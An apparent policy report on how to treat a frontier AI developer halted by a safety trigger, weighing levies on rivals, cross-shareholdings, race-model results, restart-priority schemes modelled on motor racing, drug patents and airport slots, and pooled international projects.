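In *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander described another way to think about a lead. He first explained why almost nobody there wanted a simple six-month pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies might make one large, dangerous jump afterward instead of several small ones. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would hurt them for no gain.

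A "surgical pause" is meant to fix this through its timing and length. It should start just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on. It should last almost as long as the lead. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years. This gives the West as much time as possible for safety research while still letting it arrive first.

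Alexander describes this as leading laboratories "burning their lead time for safety". He notes that a single leader could in theory do it without an agreement, although cooperation would give more time. But it is possible that nobody will know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is, and supporters of the idea recommend being very conservative about both.

If a lead is mainly valuable as time to be careful, a trigger makes the leader use it for its best purpose. With an eight-week lead, A's surgical pause would last just under eight weeks. The twelve-week halt outlasts the lead by about four weeks. In Alexander's example, that would be a disaster, because a less careful developer would overtake the West and build the dangerous model first. It wouldn't be one under a trigger that also binds B, because B would stop at the same threshold. A would lose its position, but the public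 would be no less safe.

A company that justified racing to the front by promising to be careful once it got there has particularly little reason to complain if it is halted. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior that its plan is roughly to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because the lead may amount to less than a month. If CA23 is right, a halt would take from Anthropic only a short lead that it already meant to use up by pausing.

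But a company that chooses to spend its lead on a pause can pick the moment and resume before its rivals pass it, while a halted company has to wait for the auditors. The case for a surgical pause is about how leaders ought to use their lead. It doesn't show that every leader agreed to use it that way, and a company that made no such promise could fairly say so.

### The charge of self-interest

If a halted leader asked for payment, people would also suspect leaders' motives for having called for restraint. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since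 Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In his view, Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making every company adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has.

Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. He argues that if their salaries match those of Anthropic's staff, the money will come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and points out that supervisors can work inside banks only because governments require it.

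The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar charge from the political right, arguing that heavy regulation would burden new companies more than rich, established ones. It also questions the independence of METR, which tests AI models and which Amodei has suggested as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of METR's funding comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister.

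If these critics are right, a leader stopped by a rule it helped design can hardly ask others to cover its costs, because it expected to gain from the rule and took the risk that it would lose instead.

These objections can be answered. Amodei did not ask for trust in voluntary restraint alone. In the passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His November outline, which came after Karpf's article, would make both the evaluators and the trigger compulsory, which answers Karpf's point about banks. It would apply only to frontier companies, so it wouldn't crush a small newcomer as the magazine fears, though it might burden a company just reaching the frontier.

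*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) also reports Amodei's reason for changing his mind. He said that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, but that the situation was now "totally different". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the call, which they would have little reason to do if it only helped Anthropic. Their support is still consistent with the charge that the established companies would all benefit together.

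Self-interest is also an odd explanation for a leader proposing a rule that would stop it first. It makes sense if the leader expects to pass the test while its rivals fail, or expects the rule to keep smaller companies from catching up, but much less sense if only the leader is halted and loses its lead as a result. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes readings of Amodei's essay that range from marketing before a share sale to a warning that doesn't go far enough. Alberto takes Amodei at his word, since one can find flaws in the proposal without doubting his motives. Whether a company has a fair claim to compensation likewise doesn't depend on whether its motives are selfish or sincere.

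Motive could still matter, because a company that lobbied for a particular trigger arguably consented to its consequences, including being the first to stop. That would weaken Anthropic's claim to compensation more than its rivals'. Altman endorsed pacing and accepted outside evaluators, and Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", but neither agreed to have his own company halted without payment. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement amounts to a full endorsement of Amodei's plan.

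### Where the position fails

The same-line argument works only if both developers are stopped at the same line in practice. Suppose that B's tests are weaker and miss the dangerous ability until B has trained for six weeks past the trigger. B then stops in week 14 instead of week 8. A restarts in week 12 but doesn't reach the level of B's stopped model until week 18. For most of that time B has the stronger model because it was tested badly. A would have a real grievance, and so would the public, which the trigger was supposed to protect from B's model as well.

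The argument also fails for followers outside the rule's jurisdiction, especially those close behind A. If the best Chinese developer is six months behind, a twelve-week halt cuts the gap to about fourteen weeks, and a second halt of the same length cuts it to about two. A single short halt therefore does little harm to A's position against foreign rivals, but a long halt or a series of them could erase its lead. China seems unlikely to adopt the same trigger soon. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

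Copying is harder to deal with because it can happen even when the rule works as intended. Suppose that in week 12 A finds a way to make its model safe and has to explain it to the auditors, who then accept the same method from B. B has been halted since week 8, so it restarts alongside A after waiting only four weeks, while A has done twelve weeks of difficult research. If A's lead had been sixteen weeks, B could have adopted the method before reaching the trigger and never stopped, which would have cut A's lead to four weeks.

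The public should want B to copy A's solution. A secret safety method protects people from only one company's models, so forbidding B to use the method would be a poor way of being fair to A. But one can believe that A deserves no payment for stopping and still think that B should pay for a solution that spared it months of research. The arguments about hazard, notice and ownership don't answer that claim, because they concern the halt and not what A produced during it.

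The leader can lose its whole lead even without copying or unequal tests. If neither company can show that its model is safe, B catches up in week 8 and both wait. If a university laboratory then publishes a solution, they restart on the same day. Nobody has cheated and the rule has treated both companies alike, but A has lost an eight-week lead that may have cost it a lot of money to gain. Someone who believes that a lead is only a temporary position in a race will see nothing to compensate. That view is easiest to hold when A led because it reached the frontier faster, and harder when A could have been further ahead but had slowed down to do the safety work that B put off.

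## Sharing revenue and benefits with the halted developer

Even if a halt is right, someone has to pay for it. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from a burden that falls on someone else should share it, even if they did nothing wrong. The more familiar polluter-pays principle charges whoever created the danger, so developer A would bear the whole cost.

When A stops, the public is safer and A's rivals win some of its customers. The public probably owes A nothing for being spared a real danger, just as towns downstream of a factory owe it nothing when it stops polluting. But if the trigger is set well below the point of danger, A gives up harmless work to provide a margin of safety, and taxpayers could reasonably cover part of its loss.

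The case for charging the rivals is stronger. B won A's customers because a rule stopped A, not because B built something better. B can object that it never asked for the halt, and that someone who washes your windows unasked can't bill you for it. But paying that bill would leave you out of pocket, whereas B would still be ahead if it handed back only part of its gain from the halt. A fair charge should therefore never exceed that gain.

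### Who pays whom

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI would pass money from the company that succeeds to everyone else. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known one, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The donated share depends on the size of the profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

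| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and must donate about $488 billion. For a company that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of such profits, the expected cost of the promise was only about $650 million, so signing early is cheap. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for instance by retraining people who had lost their jobs to AI, and a halted leader would have no special claim to it. A follower that picked up a few billion dollars of the leader's business would owe nothing, because donations in this example start only when profits pass $268 billion.

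Other plans send money in the same direction. *Democratising AI* (2023) discusses taxes as well as the Windfall Clause, and its aims include keeping the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening. Work on international benefit sharing addresses a similar concern about countries that have no frontier developer. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the company's foundation owns part of the business and will use its stake to fund philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and one other area.

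In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made it because it worried that a race to AGI would leave too little time for safety.

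If B had made that promise and A had then stopped at a trigger, B might have had to stop as well and help A with its safety case, so A would have received help instead of money. But OpenAI's charter was about a project close to success, and B could argue that a company whose safeguards had fallen behind was not safety-conscious. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company's newer principles don't mention stepping aside. In those principles, titled *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before work continues. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

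Searches turned up no published proposal for followers to pay a halted leader or for AI developers to own shares in one another, although either may exist. The closest proposals found would support safety research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that frontier developers could agree to commit a percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet part of their safety requirement by donating computing power to outside nonprofits.

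The 2023 paper also suggests rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs. Such a reward could pay A for a solution that its followers then copy. This report applies the two designs below, a levy and an exchange of shares, to AI by analogy with ordinary taxes and shareholdings.

### A levy on followers' revenue

A levy on followers during the halt would fund payments to the halted leader, much as levies on the remaining boats have paid for some fishing buyouts. The levy needs four parts.

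1. Base. A regulator estimates what each follower would have earned from its AI models without the halt. The levy applies only to revenue above that estimate.
2. Rate. Followers pay a fixed percentage, which has to be lower than their profit margin. Otherwise they would lose money on each extra customer and start turning people away. O'Keefe and colleagues set a similar condition for the Windfall Clause, that a company should always have a reason to earn more.
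3. Duration. The levy starts with the halt and ends when A may train again, or after six months if that comes sooner, so that A doesn't collect an income indefinitely by failing to make its safety case.
4. Recipient. The money goes to A, up to the profit it has lost. Anything left over goes back to the followers.

In an example with invented round numbers, A's halt lasts four months, half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, and the rate is 25 percent.

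| Developer | Expected revenue | Actual revenue | Change in profit | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $16.8 billion | −$1.6 billion | Receives $0.7 billion |
| B | $12 billion | $14 billion | +$1 billion | Pays $0.5 billion |
| C | $8 billion | $8.8 billion | +$0.4 billion | Pays $0.2 billion |

A recovers a little under half of its lost profit, and B and C each keep half of what they gained from the halt. The remaining $0.4 billion of A's lost revenue went to companies outside the scheme or to nobody.

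The hard part is estimating expected revenue. A follower that releases a popular product during the halt will say that it earned its new customers, and the regulator can't check how the four months would have gone without the halt. A levy on all revenue would avoid this dispute but would be less fair. At 5 percent, B would pay $0.7 billion and C would pay $0.44 billion, which is more than C gained.

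The levy also raises little money when the trigger works well. B then has to stop at the same threshold and can at most match A's current model, so few customers will move and there will be little extra revenue to tax. A loses much more business when a follower can train past the threshold, but that follower is likely to be in another country, where the regulator has less power to collect.

### Shares that developers own in one another

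Developers could instead exchange shares before anyone reaches the trigger. If B then gained from A's halt, A would own part of the gain without a regulator having to measure it.

Exchanging equal percentages would favor the smaller company, so the companies should exchange equal value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is worth $1 trillion and B is worth $500 billion. A gives B 5 percent of its shares and receives 10 percent of B's, so each stake is worth $50 billion. The shares carry no votes, so neither company can direct the other. Both companies must hold the shares until well after the first halts are likely, because B would otherwise sell its stake in A as soon as A's tests began to look worrying.

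Now a halt lowers A's value by $100 billion and raises B's by $50 billion. Leaving aside small knock-on effects, A's original owners lose $90 billion rather than $100 billion, because B bears $5 billion of the fall and A's stake in B rises by $5 billion. B's original owners gain $40 billion. The shares cover a tenth of A's loss, so covering most of it would require much larger stakes.

Similar financial ties already exist in the AI industry, though not as safety measures. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* notes that Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI gave it a share of OpenAI's future revenue. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI, according to ProMarket.

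### Why a stake in a rival can make a race safer

Shares in a rival might do more than compensate A, because they reduce what each company loses if the other wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this effect in a model where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

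A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how bad the team considers a rival's success. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with A ahead by an amount Δ. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only by going just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If B lets A win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. B will let A win as long as

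*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So A chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. Any more caution would tempt B to cut its own safety and overtake. If Δ is 0.4 and *e* is 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If *e* is 0.5, A can choose 0.8, and the chance falls to 20 percent.

Enmity also matters when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is enmity. The expected loss is ε/2, because the team wins half the time and its AI is then slightly more dangerous. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives *s* = μ/(2*e*), so halving enmity doubles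 the safety level, up to a maximum of 1.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a donation pledge to this model. The winner gives away a fraction of its prize, so the teams have less to gain by winning. Suppose *e* is 1, the pledge is 20 percent, and each team values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Under the paper's formula, the teams then behave as if *e* were about 0.87.

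Their money goes to good causes. The next step, in which it goes to the losing team, is not in either paper but follows from the same reasoning. Let each team own a fraction *k* of the other's prize, and set *e* to 1, so that B gets nothing from A's success except its stake. B now expects about (1 − *k*)(*s* − Δ) from overtaking A and *ks* from letting A win. It lets A win as long as

*s* ≤ Δ(1 − *k*)/(1 − 2*k*).

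The table shows the result when A's lead Δ is 0.4.

| Stake in the other team | Safety A chooses | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 55% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 47% | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 37.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.63 |

A 20 percent stake makes the teams behave as if *e* were 0.75. This is a bigger change than the 20 percent donation produced, because the stake pays the loser as well as reducing what the winner keeps. A also does better, because it is more likely to avoid the disaster that would destroy the whole prize. But if A were already far enough ahead to choose complete safety, it would give up part of the prize without becoming any safer. Bova and colleagues find the same for their pledge, so the companies with the largest leads would be the hardest to recruit.

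### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the race runs to the end with no trigger, auditors or halt. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one could add uncertain information, different levels of enmity or a process that unfolds over time.

The lack of auditors matters most. In the model, B threatens A because it can win by taking fewer precautions. If a trigger really binds both companies, B can't get past the threshold that way, and the stake is less necessary. It would still discourage B from hiding a dangerous ability or rushing toward the threshold.

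*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both risk losing all future profits once the better model gets ahead of what is safe. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, the stable pattern is that the leader goes a chosen distance past the safe level, then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable. The leader pauses without payment because a disaster would end its own profits. So where the danger is large and obvious, the leader may not need a payment to stop, though it could still ask for one on grounds of fairness.

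Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the contest for first place. In an illustrative calculation, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Removing only the contest for first place would close more than nine-tenths of that gap. If the original chance of catastrophe were 25 percent, it would close 69 percent of the gap.

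This supports sharing the prize, but with large reservations. Gan's main inputs are assumptions or come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the contest matters less if each company must first bear the full risk it creates. Gan also models removing the contest completely, which a 5 or 10 percent stake would not do. In the calculation, requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety still leaves a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, which is some reason not to rely on spending a levy on safety research instead.

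### Refusal, escape and weaker competition

Once A has stopped, B has no commercial reason to pay it voluntarily. The companies would have to agree earlier, while each still thinks it might stop first. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so no company risks being the only one to give something up. But then any company can block the deal by refusing to sign, and a new company can enter the race later without holding any shares. New entrants could matter a good deal, since UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a separate model in which the danger rises with the number of firms.

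A law could force domestic followers to pay, but they could move abroad. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that national AI rules may set off competition between countries, because private AI companies can generally relocate easily. A government could reduce this problem by taxing AI sales to customers in its own market, wherever the developer is based. The tax would still miss sales abroad and models that developers give away. If only domestic followers pay, the levy also weakens them against foreign rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid this in their own scheme by keeping companies that sign competitive with those that don't.

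Shares avoid the problem of collection but weaken competition. Suppose A and B each own 20 percent of the other, and B can win a customer worth $100 in profit from A by cutting its price. B's original owners keep $80 of that profit and lose $20 on their share of A, so they gain $60. With 37.5 percent stakes, the figure that produced complete safety in the table, they gain only $25. The stake makes B less willing to cut corners on safety, but equally less willing to cut prices or improve its product, which is one reason antitrust authorities might object. ProMarket raises a related concern that Nvidia could favor AI companies it has invested in when it supplies chips.

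The companies could limit the damage with a contract that pays only while a trigger is holding one of them back. B would then keep its full reward for winning customers at all other times. But it would also have almost as much reason as before to race toward the threshold, and the contract would in effect be a levy the companies had arranged among themselves. Permanent stakes could do more to slow the race, but they would weaken competition in years when nobody has to stop.

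## Guaranteeing the halted developer its place at restart

A regulator could protect the halted leader's position instead of paying for its loss. Under restart priority, the leader resumes first or keeps its place, and the burden falls on its rivals, which have to wait. The guarantee could take at least three forms.

1. Head start. The leader resumes some weeks before anyone else may train past the trigger.
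2. Held line. Nobody trains past the trigger until the auditors have cleared the leader or a deadline expires.
3. Time credit. Followers may pass as soon as the auditors clear them. The leader recovers its lost months later, through faster review or a period of exclusive rights.

### Who ends up ahead

Suppose A reaches the trigger on January 1 and needs six months to satisfy the auditors. B reaches the trigger three months after A, on April 1. The outcome depends on how quickly B satisfies the auditors, so the table covers a fast B, which needs one month, and a slow B, which needs six. The head start lasts six weeks, the held line has a nine-month deadline, and both companies work at the same speed whenever they are allowed to train.

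| Design | B needs one month | B needs six months |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | B leads by 2 months | A leads by 3 months |
| Head start | A leads by 6 weeks | A leads by 3 months |
| Held line | Level | A leads by 3 months |
| Time credit, at restart | B leads by 2 months | A leads by 3 months |
| Time credit, after the next trigger | Level | A leads by 5 months |

If B is slow, A needs no guarantee, because the same trigger holds B for as long as it held A. If B is fast, the head start puts A ahead, since A resumes on July 1 and B on August 12. The held line only produces a tie, because B is ready on May 1, waits two months and resumes on the same day as A. With a four-month deadline instead of nine, the held line would not help A, because B could proceed on May 1 anyway.

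The last row assumes that the next trigger requires four months of safety work followed by a two-month audit. A uses its credit to have the audit done during the safety work, which saves two months. The fast B reaches the trigger two months before A but takes two months longer to pass, so they finish at the same time. The slow B never gained on A, so the same credit extends A's lead to five months. A fair credit should therefore cover the lead A lost to its followers, not the whole length of the halt.

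Exclusive rights would instead bar anyone else from selling a model above the trigger for a few months after A released its new model. The fast B would have the better technology, but A would have the customers. This would hurt the public, because B would have to keep a finished and approved model off the market.

### Whether anyone has proposed this for AI

This section applies all three designs to AI by analogy. Alaga and Schuett foresaw that rivals might restart first, but their five steps don't guarantee anyone a place. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, lists seven categories of policy ideas for automated AI research, and none of the headings concerns who restarts first. One category is extending the American lead over other countries, which would protect a nation's place and not a company's. In the passage Clark quotes from their petition for pacing, employees ask for "technical and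 governance tools" and don't mention the order of restart. A less prominent plan may well guarantee the halted developer its place.

### Motor racing keeps the order and loses the gap

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the AI industry to a Formula One race under a caution flag. After an accident, drivers slow down and line up behind a safety car, and nobody may overtake. Siegler was describing that summer's voluntary pauses and was not proposing a rule for ending them. He called the analogy imperfect, mainly because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

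A caution period in motor racing preserves the order of the cars but not the distance between them, because they bunch up behind the safety car. A driver who had built a 20-second lead may restart with a rival directly behind. The rival can also change tires during the caution period and lose much less time than if the other cars were racing at full speed.

Both problems helped decide the 2021 championship at Abu Dhabi. AutoIndustriya's *FIA tweaks safety car rules after Abu Dhabi finale incident* recounts that officials let only some of the lapped cars pass the safety car, those between the leader, Lewis Hamilton, and Max Verstappen in second place. Hamilton then had to defend his lead on old tires against Verstappen on fresh ones, and lost. The teams argued over whether "any" cars in the rule meant all of them, and the FIA, which governs the sport, later amended the wording. An AI regulator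 would do better to settle the wording of its restart rule before billions of dollars depend on it.

Drivers have also abused the caution period. At the 2008 Singapore Grand Prix, Nelson Piquet Jr. crashed on purpose to bring out the safety car, which helped his teammate. An AI developer that expected to lose its lead could similarly trip the trigger early and then take its time over the safety case while its rivals were barred from overtaking it.

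Formula One has a second procedure, the virtual safety car, that better preserves the gaps between cars. Every driver has to slow by about a third wherever they are on the track, so the time gaps stay roughly the same. The AI counterpart is an industry-wide halt or speed limit. Under a leader-only trigger, B keeps going at full speed for three months after A has stopped, and a rule about overtaking can't restore the three months of lead that A loses.

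### Drug patents pay back part of the time, later

The time credit has a close precedent in American drug law. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of the application, but a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and by then much of the patent may have run out. In the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, Congress let companies recover some of this time. FDA's *Small Business Assistance* guide sets out the calculation:

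extension = ½ × (testing time) + (approval time)

Testing time runs from the start of human trials under an FDA exemption to the application for approval, and approval time runs from the application to the decision. Only time after the patent was issued counts, and the company loses credit for any period in which it didn't pursue approval diligently. The extension can't exceed five years, and it can't leave the company with more than 14 years of patent life after approval. A drug that spent six years in testing and two in approval would get an extension of 3 + 2 = 5 years. If its patent still had ten years to run at approval, the 14-year limit would reduce the extension to four.

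The caps can greatly reduce the time a company recovers. Merck waited almost 12 years for approval of one drug and recovered five, National Law Review reports. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a study of 170 top-selling drugs that first faced generic competition between 2000 and 2012. About half had received an extension, and the median extension was 2.75 years.

Under the same formula, if A spent four months of its six-month halt on safety work and the auditors took the other two, A would earn a credit of 2 + 2 = 4 months. If A had idled for one of those four months, it would earn 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 months. This division is sensible because A would bear half of the delay that it can shorten by working harder and none of the delay that the auditors cause.

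The diligence rule would also discourage A from delaying to hold up its rivals. *Extension of patent term*, the statute on govinfo, defines diligence as the attention, continuous effort and timeliness reasonably expected of an applicant, and it lets outsiders challenge a company's record within 180 days. But according to the undated FDA guide, nobody had yet filed such a challenge, so an AI regulator should probably check diligence itself rather than wait for complaints.

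Patent restoration extends a company's time as the only seller, but it makes up for only half of the testing time, subject to caps, and the company has to wait years for the benefit. That delay would hurt more in AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A credit that A could use only at the next trigger would come too late to restore those months.

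The drug case also differs because a drug company already holds a legal monopoly, which the act lengthens for the approved uses of a single patent. A has only a lead, so an exclusive right to sell above the trigger would be a new monopoly and a much larger favor than the drug companies received.

### Airport slots hold a place that others can use

At busy airports in the European Union, an airline that uses at least 80 percent of a series of takeoff and landing slots has first claim on the same series a year later. If it uses fewer, it can lose them. When the pandemic began, this rule gave airlines a reason to fly empty planes. Flights in European airspace fell by up to 90 percent in March and April 2020, according to the European Commission.

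Under *Regulation (EU) 2020/459 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), airport coordinators treated all slots from March 1 to October 24 as used. For dates after April 8, an airline had to hand back the slots it didn't need. Other airlines could then use them temporarily, but did not gain a claim to them for the following year.

The EU extended the full waiver to March 2021 and then withdrew it in steps. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a negotiating text for the next stage, set the required share at 50 percent. The share rose to 64 percent for summer 2022 (Baker, *European Commission extends slot relief rules*, 2021). WiredGov's *MEPs revamp pandemic relief measures for aviation sector* gives 75 percent for the following winter and 80 percent from summer 2023.

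The slot relief kept an airline's place in the schedule but didn't bring back passengers or revenue. The EU also worried about airlines that had no slots to protect. The Council text gave priority to an airline that had flown at least five borrowed slots in a series, if the original holder didn't want it back.

A halted AI developer has a few assets that resemble slots, such as reserved chips, electricity contracts and a place in the auditors' queue. It could lend its idle chips to outside safety researchers and get them back when it restarts. The guarantee could also shrink as the halt goes on, so a leader halted for a year would have less protection than one halted for two months.

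The slot rules fit the halted leader poorly in one respect. The EU granted relief because the pandemic was beyond the airlines' control. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2038 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), an airline under an EU operating ban, which regulators impose for safety failings, can't excuse its unused slots this way. A developer halted because its safeguards fell behind looks more like the banned airline than like one grounded by the pandemic. But if nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case, A is more like an airline whose destination has closed its borders.

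### Weaknesses and repairs

A guaranteed place doesn't stop B from getting stronger while it waits. B can buy chips, collect data and hire people. If this lets B train 25 percent faster than A after the restart, B makes up a six-week head start in 24 weeks. A ban on such preparation would be hard to enforce and would waste time that could go into useful work. Drug law permits similar preparation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* describes a safe harbor that protects makers of generic drugs from patent suits while they prepare their applications. The best fix is to let A prepare too, by ordering chips and running experiments on models below the trigger. Both companies have a model at the threshold from April 1, so B's preparations give it a special advantage mainly if the halt forbids A from making its own. If A has run short of money, permission to prepare doesn't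 help, and only the financial remedies would.

The guarantee can also make a safer developer wait for a less safe one. In the example, the auditors accept B's safety case on May 1, two months before A's. With a head start for A, B can't resume until August 12, so it loses almost 15 weeks because its rival's safety work went badly. A company that expected this would have little reason to finish its safety case early. The guarantee should therefore shrink to a short grace period, say 30 days, once the auditors accept a follower's case. During that period, B would show A its method for a fee. If A could use the method to pass within the 30 days, the two would restart together. Otherwise B would resume on May 31 and lead by one month instead of two. A would still get some protection, and a good safety method would reach a second company sooner.

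The pressure on the regulator is harder to deal with. Westover already expects auditors to yield to commercial pressure from the halted company. Under a held line or a head start, B can't move until the auditors clear A, so B also wants them to clear it, as do both companies' investors. A deadline helps if it releases only followers that have passed their own audit and never excuses A from passing. But a time credit reduces the pressure more. Under the drug formula, A gets back every month the auditors spend on its case, so it has less reason to hurry them. For drugs, the FDA determines how long its review took, and the Patent Office then sets the extension. An AI regulator could copy this division by having one body judge safety and another award the credit afterward. The credit should only shorten the wait for auditors, because using it to skip safety work would move the danger to the next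 trigger.

Finally, the guarantee can do real damage because it doesn't bind developers outside the jurisdiction. Suppose a foreign developer, C, is six months behind A in January. It reaches the trigger on July 1 and keeps training. Without restart priority, B would have passed the trigger two months earlier on an approved safety case and would be ahead of C. With a six-week head start for A, B passes it six weeks after C. The government could refuse to let C sell its model in the domestic market, but it couldn't control what C sold elsewhere or used itself. It would do better to cancel the queue as soon as it had good evidence that a foreign developer was close to the trigger. Any domestic company with an approved safety case could then go ahead at once, and A would lose its guaranteed place but would still have to pass its own audit.

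## Pooling frontier development in an international project

Restart priority leaves A and B as rivals, so each can still lose ground when the other's safety work goes well. Governments would end that rivalry by moving frontier development into one jointly owned project and forbidding anyone to train comparable models outside it. Suppose A's owners hold half of the project, B's owners hold a quarter and governments hold the rest. If the project reaches a trigger and the halt costs it $40 billion, A's owners lose $20 billion and B's owners lose $10 billion. B can't overtake A during the halt, because the two companies no longer build separate models.

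Pooling settles the fairness problem only among the members, since a developer beyond the reach of the ban can keep training while the project waits. It also moves the dispute to the start of the project, when someone has to decide what A gets for giving up its lead. A could receive cash, a share of the project, a seat on its board, a license to sell its models, or nothing. The published designs concentrate on which countries should join and how they should vote, so readers often have to infer the terms for the company.

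### Projects that states would own

In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still make narrow AI, which handles a limited kind of task. The consortium would distribute its benefits among the states that signed, so a halted developer would depend on its own government for any share.

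A "CERN for AI" would be less sweeping. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which its member states fund roughly in proportion to national income and govern with one vote each. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that Europe create a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train its own models and advance safety research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar partnership of "bridge powers", countries that don't want to depend on either the United States or China, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Without a ban on other frontier work, such a project would not pool anything A and B own, and would only add another follower behind a halted leader.

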